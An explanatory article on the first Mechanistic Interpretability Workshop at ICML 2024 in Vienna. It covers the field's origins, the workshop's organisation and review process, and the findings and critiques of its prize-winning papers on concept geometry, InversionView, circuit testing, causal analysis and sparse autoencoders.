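# The first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, ICML 2024, Vienna

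## What was the workshop, and why was it held?

The first Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop took place in Vienna on Saturday 27 July 2024. It was a one-day meeting at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main yearly conferences, in room Lehar 1 of the Messe Wien congress centre, according to the organisers' site for ICML (2024). Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to reverse engineer the algorithms that a trained neural network has learned. Researchers work from the network's weights, which are the numbers set by training, and its activations, which are the numbers it computes at an internal layer while processing an input. The organisers accepted 93 papers and billed the event as the first academic workshop on the subject.

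Seven people organised the workshop: Fazl Barez, a research fellow at the University of Oxford; Mor Geva, an assistant professor at Tel Aviv University and visiting researcher at Google Research; Lawrence Chan and Kayo Yin, PhD students at UC Berkeley; Atticus Geiger of the Pr(Ai)2R Group; Neel Nanda, a research engineer at Google DeepMind; and Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT. ICML's listing, *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*, omits Geiger, but the organisers' site and Nanda's public announcement include him. Geiger also sat on the workshop's panel, with Naomi Saphra, Stella Biderman and Arthur Conmy.

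### Reading an algorithm out of a network

Developers choose how a neural network learns, but they do not write the procedure it ends up following. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good, and the resulting procedure is hidden in those weights. In his July talk *Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda (2024) compared recovering this procedure to working back from a compiled program to something like its source code.

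*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) described how a transformer, the standard design for language models, can continue a repeated pattern. Suppose the text so far is A B A, where A and B are any two tokens (the words or pieces of words in which the model handles text). B is a sensible guess for the next token, and the model predicts it using a pair of attention heads in different layers. Attention heads are components that carry information from earlier places in the text to later ones. The first head copies into each place a record of the token just before it, so the place that holds B also records that A came before. When the model reaches the second A, the other head, called the induction head, finds the place with that record and raises the probability that B comes next. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", the same pair of heads makes "sat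 on the mat" more likely.

The rule works whatever A and B are, so the heads do not rely on word pairs memorised in training. Olsson and colleagues, including Nanda, checked this by feeding models a sequence of random tokens twice, so that knowledge of ordinary English would not help. They also proposed that induction heads might account for most of a model's ability to predict better as it reads more context. They studied 34 transformers over the course of training and switched off individual heads more than 50,000 times. In small models built only from attention heads, removing the induction heads badly damaged that ability. For large models, the evidence was mostly that the heads appear early in training, just when the ability jumps. The mechanism is well established in small networks, but how much it contributes to the ability in large ones was still a conjecture.

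Much of the field's vocabulary comes from earlier work on images. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the image classifier InceptionV1. They used *feature* to mean a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in activation space (a weighted combination of neurons). One family of features responds to curves, with each feature responding to a different orientation. A *circuit* is a subset of the network's components said to carry out a particular behaviour. In one circuit, a car detector uses features for windows in the upper part of its field of view and for wheels in the lower part.

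In the next layer, to the researchers' surprise, the network spread the car feature across several neurons that mainly detected dogs. They named this *superposition*, and the hypothesis is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features overlap. This is possible because a space of $n$ dimensions, though it has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, has room for exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two seldom appear together. But superposition makes the network much harder to interpret. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections.

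By 2024 the favoured remedy was the *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary (hence its other name, dictionary learning). For an activation vector $x$ it looks for

$$x \approx \sum_i f_i d_i$$

where the $d_i$ are the dictionary's directions, more numerous than the dimensions of $x$, and most of the scores $f_i$ are zero. Training penalises both the error in the reconstruction and the total size of the scores, which pushes the autoencoder to explain each activation with few entries. In Nanda's example, the activation for "king" is roughly a "male" direction plus a "royalty" direction. Nobody tells the autoencoder which concepts to find; the hope is that sparsity alone will lead it to ones a person can recognise.

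By then, AI companies had applied the method to models as large as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers amplified a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude, the model described itself as the bridge, which Nanda took as good evidence, though not proof, that such features are part of the model's computation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey led by one of the workshop's organisers, lists known weaknesses of the method, including that an autoencoder can find different features when it is retrained from a different random start.

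### What a place at ICML meant

ICML workshops rank below the main conference, but organisers have to compete to hold one. ICML's call for proposals described workshops as an informal forum for emerging research questions. Each lasted one day, on the Friday or Saturday after the main programme. Applicants submitted two-page proposals by 15 February 2024 and learned the outcome on 27 March. The criteria included fit with ICML, the promise and novelty of the topic, the organisers' expertise, and how much time the programme left for discussion and contributed papers. The topic also had to matter to a sizeable part of the ICML community. The conference livestreamed and recorded each workshop and gave its organisers five free registrations, but did not pay for anyone's travel.

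Han, Gomez Rodriguez and colleagues, writing about workshops at NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, said that good ones help to clarify common problems and compare competing frameworks. Mechanistic interpretability could clearly benefit from this. In 2020 Olah and colleagues had described interpretability as "pre-paradigmatic", a term from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, meaning that researchers had not agreed on what they were studying, which methods to use, or how to judge results. They also described some anxiety in the field that outsiders did not take it seriously.

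ICML's acceptance of the workshop partly addressed that anxiety. The workshop chairs had judged the topic worth a day of the conference, but they had not endorsed any particular finding. The papers were non-archival, so acceptance did not count as formal publication and authors could submit the same work elsewhere.

### The field before the workshop

People had been looking inside neural networks since the 1980s, according to Barez and colleagues, who mention work from the early 1990s that extracted simple finite-state machines from recurrent networks. The Vienna workshop's closest predecessor, though, came from natural language processing (NLP), the field of computer science that deals with human language. NLP researchers had been publishing studies of the internals of language models since about 2016.

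In 2018 some of them started a workshop called BlackboxNLP. It met in Brussels as part of a major NLP conference, on 1 November according to its proceedings (Association for Computational Linguistics, *1st EMNLP Workshop BlackboxNLP*, 2018). Its organisers, Alishahi, Chrupała and Linzen, reported 75 submissions and more than 600 sign-ups in *Analyzing and Interpreting Neural Networks for NLP* (2019). Giulianelli and colleagues won the best-paper award for work that would have fit in at the Vienna workshop. They trained a simple classifier to read, from a language model's internal states, whether the subject of a sentence was singular or plural, and traced where and when the model held that information. When they adjusted the internal states in the direction that would correct the classifier's mistakes, the language model's own predictions improved.

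At the same workshop, Zhang and Bowman reported that a classifier could identify parts of speech quite accurately from the activations of a network with random, untrained weights. Decoding something from a network's activations is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned it, since the classifier may have learned it instead. This remains a concern in this kind of research. By 2020, the subject was established enough in NLP for the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) to give it a track at its main conference.

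*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the name "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah and the Circuits thread, a series of articles that he and his colleagues at OpenAI began in March 2020 with *Zoom In*. Machine learning then mostly meant image classification, and interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's answer. Saliency maps had a poor reputation. Olah later recalled a senior colleague at Google telling him that "all interpretability is bullshit", and he wanted a term that would persuade such people to reconsider his work. When researchers from the Circuits project moved to Anthropic, they began using the term for their work on language models, which NLP researchers were already studying.

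Few of the newcomers published their work where those researchers would see it. Many had come from outside NLP, or from outside machine learning altogether, drawn by the argument that language models posed an existential risk and that understanding them better might reduce it. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that until mid-2023 the newcomers shared most of their work on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and in Discord and Slack groups. Some opposed publication because they thought it would speed up dangerous capabilities. Lawrence Chan, later one of the workshop's organisers, co-wrote a forum post in 2023 on whether to publish mechanistic interpretability research.

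These researchers met in person at a two-day conference on mechanistic interpretability that MIT hosted on 6 and 7 May 2023. *Provably Safe AGI* (Omohundro, 2023), the notice of a talk given there, confirms the date. Saphra and Wiegreffe describe the conference as invite-only. That may be slightly too strong, since MIT's *Artificial Neuroscience Conference Registration* was an ordinary web form that asked for an affiliation, offered to print accepted posters and took requests for travel money. The form does not show whether an uninvited applicant would have got a place.

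The move towards academic venues had begun by then. Nanda reworked one of his studies for peer review, saying he hoped to interest academics in mechanistic interpretability. It appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2023, with Chan as a co-author. The study showed that a small network learned to add numbers modulo 113 by treating them as rotations around a circle. Later that year, BlackboxNLP invited researchers in the field to a panel about the term "mechanistic interpretability".

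### Was it the first?

Nanda announced the event in early May 2024 as "the first academic Mechanistic Interpretability workshop". If the phrase covers any research into what happens inside a network, the claim is wrong, because BlackboxNLP was held at an academic conference more than five years earlier, and hundreds of people signed up. Barez and colleagues now count much research that predates the term "mechanistic interpretability" as part of the field's history. If the phrase covers only research that went by that name, the MIT conference still came first, and MIT is an academic host.

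The Vienna workshop was the first event on record to combine the name "mechanistic interpretability", a place at an established academic conference, and an open call for papers, which reviewers judged without knowing who had written them. Slides that Wiegreffe presented in November 2024 label it "1st MI workshop". Saphra and Wiegreffe had little reason to favor the newcomers, since their paper argues that much of the newcomers' work repeats older NLP research. The workshop was therefore first in its name and institutional setting, but not in its questions or methods.

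### What the organisers wanted

In his announcement, Nanda called the workshop a "lagging indicator" of the field's growing legitimacy in academia. He thought the field was already gaining this legitimacy, and that ICML's acceptance of the workshop confirmed it. He also saw a good chance for field-building (enlarging or connecting a research field) and hoped to bring more people into the subject.

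The organisers wrote on the ICML workshop site that much of the research went on in "relatively disparate circles", with separate threads in industry and academia that each used slightly different notation and terms. They wanted to bring the two together to discuss recent progress and clarify the field's goals.

Activation patching is a good example of the problem. Researchers run a network on two inputs, copy an activation from one run into the other, and watch whether the output changes. If it does, that activation matters to the behaviour. The organisers' site groups interchange interventions, causal tracing and path patching under this heading, though the names come from different papers. Nanda's widely read 2022 guide to the field also misattributed activation patching to a paper from that year. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two groups had already applied it to neural networks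 in 2020. Geiger, who led one of those groups and published the work at BlackboxNLP, served on the same organising committee as Nanda four years later.

Saphra and Wiegreffe place the division between the NLP researchers and the newcomers motivated by AI safety. The example above also suggests this is more accurate than a division between industry and academia, since Geiger's 2020 paper and the 2022 paper that Nanda credited both came out at academic venues.

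The call for papers was broad. Nanda invited any work that advanced a principled understanding of model internals, even if it was not "traditional" mechanistic interpretability, and the site asked for negative results, software, tutorials and position papers alongside new research. The call also invited discussion of the field's assumptions, including whether features and circuits are the right way to think about networks. In response to the common criticism that researchers chose easy toy tasks, the organisers asked for cases in which mechanistic methods beat strong non-mechanistic alternatives, such as fine-tuning, in a "fair fight" on a real problem.

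## How were papers chosen, and what happened on the day?

The organisers took submissions from 12 to 29 May 2024, so anyone who learned of the workshop from Nanda's announcement had less than four weeks to prepare a paper. Authors could submit a short paper of up to four pages or a long one of up to eight. References and appendices did not count towards these limits, but reviewers did not have to read them.

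### The call for papers

The organisers' site for ICML listed six areas:

- Techniques: new methods for studying a network's internals, tests of existing methods, and benchmarks for judging later ones.
- Exploratory analysis: close, qualitative study of particular components or circuits, much as a biologist might describe an organism.
- Decoding superposition: tests of the superposition hypothesis, and tools for separating overlapping features, such as sparse autoencoders.
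- Applications: uses of interpretability on real problems, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training) and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).
- Scaling and automation: ways to rely less on human labour, which the organisers called slow, subjective and expensive.
- Basic science: open questions about how networks work, such as whether different networks learn the same features.

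The organisers wanted a "fair fight" with rival methods on real problems. One rival was the linear probe, a simple classifier that detects a property from a network's activations. Someone who only wants to know when a model is making things up may find a probe more useful than a detailed account of how it happens. A paper on applications therefore had to show that the extra detail was useful.

The site also listed discussion questions, several of them about whether the field's results could be trusted. Researchers had proposed different metrics for checking an explanation of a network, and the organisers asked which ones the field should adopt. They asked how to avoid "interpretability illusions", explanations that look convincing but misdescribe the network, and whether popular techniques produced illusions that nobody had noticed yet. They also noted that editing models' behaviour with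 these techniques often had unintended side effects, especially in larger models. Such side effects may mean that researchers only partly understood the component they changed.

The organisers also wondered how well the research, most of which was on language models, would carry over to vision, audio or protein folding. They were curious about neuroscience too, where some discoveries had come before their counterparts in AI and others after. In 2005, neuroscientists reported multimodal neurons, which respond to the same concept in different forms, such as a picture and a written name. AI researchers found similar neurons in an artificial network in 2021. Researchers found detectors for the boundary between fine and coarse detail in an image first in an artificial network, in 2021, and then in a biological one, in 2023.

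It is debatable whether all of this counts as mechanistic interpretability. Saphra and Wiegreffe find four uses of the term. In the strictest, a study must identify causal steps inside the network that help turn its input into its output. A looser technical use covers any study of a network's internals. People also use the term for whatever the mechanistic interpretability community produces, and some now use it for interpretability research in general.

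Saphra and Wiegreffe quote the workshop site's definition, which refers to reverse engineering a network's algorithms into "human-understandable mechanisms". They observe that it implies a search for causes but does not specify which methods are acceptable. That is a fair reading, though elsewhere on the site the organisers wrote that principled techniques "ideally involve causally intervening on the model". This was only a preference, and a purely descriptive study of one neuron could still qualify as exploratory analysis, so in effect the call used the looser technical definition. Nanda stated that definition more directly a year later, in the newsletter of the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2025), when he invited work that improves "our ability to use the internal states of neural networks to understand them".

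### Tools, datasets and other unusual submissions

Authors could also send things that are hard to publish as ordinary research papers. The organisers gave examples of most of them:

- software, such as TransformerLens, a library for inspecting language models that Nanda had helped to create;
- models and datasets, such as the Pythia language models, or MultiBERTs, a set of copies of one language model trained from different random starts;
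- coding tutorials and clear explanations of ideas that earlier papers had explained badly;
- position pieces on future uses of the field or on unsettled concepts, such as what a feature is;
- negative results, provided they were rigorous.

The organisers encouraged tools and tutorials because they thought introductory material and easy-to-use software had contributed a lot to the field's rapid growth by helping newcomers start research sooner.

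An exchange under Nanda's announcement gives some idea of how he judged whether a submission fitted. The developer of a tool called comgra asked whether a paper about it would be appropriate, since the tool was "not directly research on mechanistic interpretability". Comgra records what happens inside a network during training and lets the user sort the records into categories, for example to compare the network's internal values on stories whose characters differ in race. The developer meant it more for getting a quick overview and spotting anomalies than for testing a particular hypothesis.

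After a skim, Nanda thought the tool looked relevant, but he wanted the paper to argue that it was useful to mechanistic interpretability researchers specifically, with usefulness to other people as a bonus. The developer replied that everyone in the field needs to inspect models, so the fit seemed natural, and asked whether the argument had to be more specific. Nanda suggested writing the paper so that a researcher would finish it wanting to use the library, perhaps by giving examples of hard tasks that the library made easy. The developer also asked which other tools to compare it with, and got a list of five libraries to discuss.

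Nanda's advice set a fairly lenient standard for a paper's subject and a stricter one for its argument. The call similarly required anyone submitting a paper outside the six areas to argue convincingly that it moved the field forward. Nanda's comments were informal, though, and submissions still had to pass review.

### How the review worked

Authors submitted papers through OpenReview, a website that many machine learning conferences use for peer review. The review was double blind, meaning that authors and reviewers were not told each other's names. Reviewers judged originality, technical strength and relevance to the workshop's topics. Anonymity was probably imperfect, because many people in the field shared their work on blogs and forums, where a reviewer might already have read it. Still, hiding names gave unknown authors a better chance.

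People without an institutional email address could wait up to two weeks for a moderator to approve their OpenReview account, which mattered in a field with many independent researchers. The organisers advised anyone affected to register by 14 May, two days after submissions opened.

The workshop was non-archival, and the organisers accepted papers that were under review elsewhere or had been presented at other workshops. They excluded papers already accepted by a peer-reviewed conference or journal, so researchers could not present their papers from ICML's main programme again on the Saturday. This left more room for unfinished and recent work, but it also kept out some research that had passed a more demanding review. The organisers later relaxed the rule, and in the workshop's April 2026 newsletter, *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026*, they invited papers that the ICML main conference had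 already accepted.

Authors were due to hear the decisions on 23 June, 25 days after the deadline, and had until 14 July to send in final versions.

### Submissions, acceptances and prizes

The organisers accepted 93 papers. On their site for the next workshop, NeurIPS's *Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop* (2025), they put the number of submissions in 2024 at "140+". If there were exactly 140, the acceptance rate was

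$$\frac{93}{140} \approx 66\%$$

and any additional submissions would lower it. With 149, for instance, it would be 62%. The organisers gave the figure in passing, as evidence of the field's growth, and did not explain whether it includes papers that authors withdrew.

The workshop accepted roughly two in three papers, so acceptance meant that reviewers had found a paper sound and relevant enough to show, not that they ranked it among the best in the field. The number of submissions, which is perhaps more informative, was nearly twice the 75 that BlackboxNLP received for its first meeting in 2018, although research on language models had grown enormously in between.

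The organisers awarded $1,000 for the best paper, $500 for second place and $250 for third. They also gave two of a possible five honourable mentions, which carried no money, so about one in twenty accepted papers received a prize or mention. Authors may have valued the recognition more than the money. Saarland University publicly congratulated the four authors who won second prize (*Top Paper Prize at the ICML 2024 Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*, 2024).

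### The day in Vienna

Anyone with a registration for ICML's workshops could attend, whatever their research experience. They did not need to register for the main conference or sign up separately for this workshop. According to the organisers' site, the programme ran until 17:00, and the sessions began at these times:

| Start | Session |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | Welcome and talk by David Bau |
| 09:30 | Oral presentations |
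| 10:30 | First spotlight session |
| 11:00 | First poster session |
| 12:00 | Panel |
| 13:00 | Lunch |
| 14:00 | Second spotlight session |
| 14:30 | Second poster session |
| 15:30 | Coffee |
| 16:00 | Talk by Asma Ghandeharioun |
| 16:30 | Talk by Chris Olah (remote) |

An evening social followed at 18:30, for which people had to apply.

Accepted papers had four of the eight hours: two for posters, one for oral presentations and one for spotlights, which are shorter talks. This fits ICML's selection criteria, which favoured workshops that left time for contributed papers. That was still not much time for 93 papers. If every paper had a poster and the organisers divided them evenly, each one-hour session had 46 or 47, and a visitor who spent three minutes at each poster would have seen fewer than half of them. The schedule does not name the papers chosen for talks, but the blogger fxnnxc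 places *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, which received an honourable mention, among the orals and spotlights in *Review on causality for mechanistic interpretability in ICML 2024*.

ICML's listing marks the invited talks, orals, spotlights and panel as recorded on SlidesLive, a video platform. It gives no titles or summaries for the invited talks, and no attendee seems to have published a transcript or detailed account of them. The speakers' earlier research suggests why the organisers chose them. Bau, a professor at Northeastern University, helped introduce causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to find where a language model stores facts. Ghandeharioun, of Google, had led the work on Patchscopes, a method that copies an activation into a second prompt so that the model puts its content into words. The organisers cited both methods in their call. Olah, who had coined the field's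 name, led interpretability research at Anthropic.

The panelists came from different parts of the field. Naomi Saphra, of Harvard University, came from the NLP interpretability community. Atticus Geiger had published at BlackboxNLP and was one of the workshop's organisers. Stella Biderman was from EleutherAI, which developed the Pythia models, and Arthur Conmy, of Google DeepMind, had worked on automating the search for circuits.

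At least two of them had reason to disagree about what the field should count as an explanation. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite Geiger and his colleagues among those who argue for an especially demanding definition of mechanistic interpretability, under which an explanation has to trace a complete causal path from the network's input, through its internal representations, to its output. Identifying induction heads, one of the field's best-known findings, would not be enough, because researchers would also have to explain how the model recognises repeated text and how it gets from the heads' output to its final prediction. Few researchers have adopted this standard, and it would exclude most of the field's early work.

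In a paper released three months after the workshop, Saphra and Wiegreffe extended their complaint about repeated research to sparse autoencoders. The organisers had said they were "particularly excited" to see more work on this method. A sparse autoencoder may find a feature that is active whenever a certain topic comes up, but that alone does not show that the network uses the feature. To find out, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the output changes, which takes a lot of computation for a large dictionary of features. Linear probes had faced the same objection for years. Only the recording would show whether Saphra raised any of this in Vienna.

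Two planned items are missing from the final schedule. In his May announcement, Nanda listed Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at UC Berkeley, as a fourth speaker. The organisers' site also mentioned a hands-on tutorial for exploring recent results with TransformerLens. The organisers gave no public reason for either change. The loss of the tutorial probably mattered more to beginners, since nothing else on the schedule was specifically for them.

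## What did the prize-winning papers find, and how have they held up?

Two of the five prize-winning papers offered new ways to describe what a network represents. The other three tested circuits, causal interventions and sparse autoencoders, which the field already relied on.

### Concepts as shapes

Many researchers suspect that language models represent concepts as directions. They can look for the male–female direction by comparing pairs such as "king" and "queen", but "animal" has no natural opposite to compare it with. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) won first prize for its account of how a model might represent such concepts and how "animal" relates to "mammal" and "dog".

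In its last step, a language model turns the text so far into a vector and takes the dot product of that vector with a vector for each token in its vocabulary. The larger the product, the more probable the token. Park and colleagues first rescaled the token vectors so that they spread equally in all directions, a step called whitening. They then counted a vector as representing "animal" only if adding it to the text's vector makes animal words more probable without changing how probable mammals are relative to birds. Every animal word, such as "cat" or "dog", must therefore have the same dot product with the "animal" vector, and all other words must have a dot product of zero with it.

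This leads to right angles. If $\ell$ stands for a concept's vector, then

$$\ell_{\text{animal}} \cdot (\ell_{\text{dog}} - \ell_{\text{animal}}) = 0$$

In a made-up two-dimensional example, "animal" could be (2, 0), "dog" (2, 3) and "cat" (2, −3). Dog and cat are equally far along the animal axis. The difference between "dog" and "animal" is (0, 3), which is perpendicular to that axis. The vectors for a set of alternatives form the corners of a shape, so those for mammal, bird, fish and reptile form a tetrahedron.

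Park and colleagues tested the theory on two models, Gemma-2B and Llama 3 8B, with 593 noun and 364 verb concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. They estimated each vector from 70% of a concept's words, and the remaining words were mostly where the theory predicted. Adding the vector that leads from "plant" to "animal" raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.13 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 170. It left the log-odds of reptile words over mammal words nearly unchanged on average (−0.06), but the standard deviation was 1.22, so the odds for individual pairs of words often shifted by a factor of three or so.

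Two posts on LessWrong disputed what this showed. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* applied the prize-winners' code to emotions and to random categories, one of which contained "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine", and found much the same right angles and shapes. The longer *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* found them even with untrained token vectors. The critics attributed this to the fact that almost any two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. In $n$ dimensions, the cosine of the angle between them is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.02 for Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions.

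They also showed that nested word lists can produce the result even when the lists have no meaning. Suppose the vocabulary is six letters with perpendicular vectors of length 1, and someone calls a, b and c a category. On Park and colleagues' definition, the category's vector is $(a+b+c)/3$. Its dot product with $a$ and its dot product with itself are both 1/3, so it is perpendicular to the difference between $a$ and the category's vector.

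Park replied that the critics had not estimated a vector for joy in their plot of joy and sadness, and that the two were not perpendicular once one did. But he agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines, and the team added several:

- They replaced each concept's parent with a random concept. The right angles disappeared, so high dimensions alone do not explain them. (If "dog" and "animal" were just two unrelated perpendicular vectors of equal length, the cosine between "animal" and "dog minus animal" would be −0.71.)
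- They shuffled the vectors among the tokens, which destroyed the meaning of each concept but kept the lists nested. The right angles survived, as the critics' argument predicts.
- They drew a separate 70% sample of words for each concept, so that a child's sample no longer sat inside its parent's. With shuffled vectors, the cosine now moved to around −0.2. With the real ones it stayed near zero.

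The last comparison is good evidence that meaning contributes to the right angles, but the prize-winning version of the paper did not include it. The critics' point about shapes held up better. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions almost automatically form the corners of such shapes, and Park mainly replied that the team's contribution there was the definition.

The revised paper became an oral presentation at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which Park and colleagues say put it in the top 1.8% of submissions. Later research has narrowed its claims. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) confirms that models arrange concepts hierarchically, but attributes this to how often words appear near one another. The same arrangement appears in word2vec, an older and much simpler method for turning words into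 vectors, and it does not require exact right angles. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) notes that Park and colleagues' method handles only concepts that fit in a single token, so it cannot place Babe Ruth among the baseball players. The method also applies only to a model's final layer, as Park and colleagues acknowledged, and *Linear Representations* extends the study of hierarchies to intermediate layers.

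### Reading an activation from its inputs

A linear probe can detect only a property that the researcher thought to look for. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) won second prize for *InversionView*, which avoids this limitation. They looked for the inputs that produce nearly the same activation at a given point in a network. Suppose sentences about John, such as "John is on leave today" and "John has a cute dog", produce nearly the same activation, and sentences about anyone else produce different ones. The activation then encodes little beyond the fact that the subject is John.

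More formally, they wanted the set of inputs

$$\{x : D(f(x), z) \le \epsilon\}$$

where $z$ is the activation under study, $f(x)$ is the activation that input $x$ produces at the same place, and $D$ is a measure of distance. Nobody can check every possible input, so they proceeded as follows:

1. They ran the network on many inputs and saved the activations.
2. They trained a second model, the decoder, to regenerate an input from its activation.
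3. They gave the decoder the activation they wanted to understand, with some noise for variety, and had it generate candidate inputs.
4. They ran each candidate through the original network and checked whether its activation fell within the threshold $\epsilon$, which was 0.1 in the three main studies.
5. They looked for what the inputs inside the threshold had in common and the ones outside it lacked.

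One study examined a small transformer trained to add three-digit numbers. Three attention heads collected the hundreds digits and a fourth collected the tens digits, which determine whether to carry. But the network did not reliably carry from the ones place all the way to the hundreds. In 157 + 246, for example, the tens digits add up to 9, so the first digit of the answer depends on whether the ones digits carry. The network got 98% of test sums right, and all its mistakes were of this kind. Predicting a network's errors is a stronger test of an explanation than plausibly describing its successes. Activation patching also supported the explanation.

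Huang and colleagues also applied InversionView to a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model predicts "Mary". Wang and colleagues had traced this behaviour, called indirect object identification, to 26 attention heads, using various methods tailored to the task. The InversionView results suggested a different interpretation for only three of them.

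The method still depends on judgement. Huang and colleagues adjusted the threshold until the inputs shared a coherent concept, which leaves some room for confirmation bias. Running the candidates through the original network removes wrong ones, but it cannot add inputs that the decoder fails to generate. If the decoder never generates a certain kind of input, the activation will seem to encode more than it does. They examined only selected heads in the largest model they tried, which had 1.5 billion parameters. NeurIPS accepted the paper later in 2024.

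### Do known circuits pass a test?

Researchers had treated the "Mary" circuit as something close to an established result. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, won third prize for asking whether it and five other published circuits behave as a circuit should. They described a network as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and other components and whose edges carry one component's output to another. A circuit keeps some of the edges. They set three ideal criteria and a statistical test for each:

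- Equivalence: the circuit should do the task as well as the whole model. On a random example, each should have about an even chance of outperforming the other. Shi and colleagues allowed the circuit's chance to lie anywhere between 40% and 60%.
- Independence: without the circuit, the rest of the model should know nothing useful about the task, so its scores should be statistically independent of the full model's.
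- Minimality: the circuit should have no spare edges. They added random paths to the circuit and measured how much it mattered to remove an edge from one of those. Removing a genuine edge should matter more.

Two of the six circuits were synthetic. Researchers had made them by compiling programs into transformers, so the correct circuit was known in each case. Other researchers had found the remaining four in trained models. Among these four, the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation, and the greater-than circuit completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a number above 73.

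| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two synthetic circuits | compiled from programs | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | small transformer | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | small transformer | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

The greater-than and indirect object circuits failed every test. Both come from GPT-2 small, a larger model than the ones behind the induction and docstring circuits. Still, each matched the model's behaviour better than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Shi and colleagues could also remove about half the edges of the greater-than circuit, and a fifth of those in the indirect object circuit, with little loss. The original researchers seem to have found important parts of each mechanism but not its exact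 boundaries. InversionView's agreement with Wang and colleagues is compatible with this, since it concerns what individual heads encode.

A pass on equivalence or independence means only that the test found no violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss one. The results also depend on how researchers remove an edge. When Shi and colleagues patched in signals from a similar input, such as the same sentence with 1901 in place of 1973, removing either GPT-2 circuit did more damage than removing the entire model, which makes little sense if damage measures importance. This did not happen when they set the signals to zero instead. NeurIPS accepted this paper too.

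### Causes that a test can miss

Researchers who use activation patching and related methods assume that a component matters if changing it changes the output. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024), which received an honourable mention, examines what happens when they also assume that a component does not matter if changing it has no effect.

Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle breaks. Without Suzy's rock it would still have broken, and the same goes for Billy's. Anyone who tests the rocks one at a time will conclude that neither broke the bottle. Neurons can behave in the same way. Take a neuron $B$ that has a maximum output of 1:

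$$B = \min(1, A_1 + A_2)$$

If $A_1$ and $A_2$ are both 1, switching off either leaves $B$ at 1, and only switching off both brings it to 0. Researchers could find such pairs by testing every combination of components, but even 20 components have more than a million combinations.

In a related and well-documented problem, some attention heads act as backups, contributing little until a researcher disables the head that normally does the job. Mueller conceded that nobody had yet demonstrated the two-rocks case in a large language model, where several causes often add to an effect and each one's contribution can be measured, so it is unclear how much researchers miss in practice. Missed backups might be one reason circuits fail the independence test, since the rest of the model could still do part of the task without the circuit, though Shi and colleagues did not investigate this.

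Mueller also warned that one component in a circuit can affect a second, and the second can affect the output, without the first having any effect on the output. Similarly, a boulder rolling towards a hiker makes the hiker duck, and ducking lets the hiker survive, but the boulder does not cause the hiker to survive. A search that keeps only components with a measurable effect on the output will drop the first component, and with it part of the explanation. An earlier study of Pythia 70M, a small language model, had found a feature that promotes the next number in a list, but nothing that fed into it. Mueller searched for what activates that feature and found detectors for single numbers, then for lists of numbers, then for increasing sequences.

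He recommended using more varied data and turning a component on when it is inactive, as well as turning it off when it is active. In the bottle example, turning a component on corresponds to throwing one rock when nobody else is throwing, which shows that one rock is enough. He did not suggest giving up interventions, which are unusually easy to do in a neural network.

### Scoring sparse autoencoders

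Nobody has a list of the features that a language model uses, so nobody can check directly whether a sparse autoencoder has found them. The other honourable mention, *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024), used games, where such a list is easier to write. It studied two small language models, one trained on 16 million chess games and the other on 20 million Othello games. The models had seen only lists of moves, but earlier research had shown that linear probes could recover the position of the pieces from the models' activations.

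Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 autoencoders for each game and gave them two scores, both running from 0 to 1. For *coverage*, they took each fact about the board, such as "there is a knight on f3", found the single feature that best detected it, and averaged the results. For *reconstruction*, they picked out features that were right at least 95% of the time about some fact, and tried to rebuild the whole board from them. The best results were:

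| Score | Autoencoder, untrained model | Autoencoder, trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

The untrained model's low scores address the old worry that one can decode things even from a network that has learned nothing. On the trained model, the probes outscored the autoencoders. The probes had an advantage because their training data included the right answers, but their scores show that the information was in the activations and that the autoencoders missed some of it. Low coverage alongside high reconstruction also suggests that the features often stood for combinations of facts and seldom for single facts.

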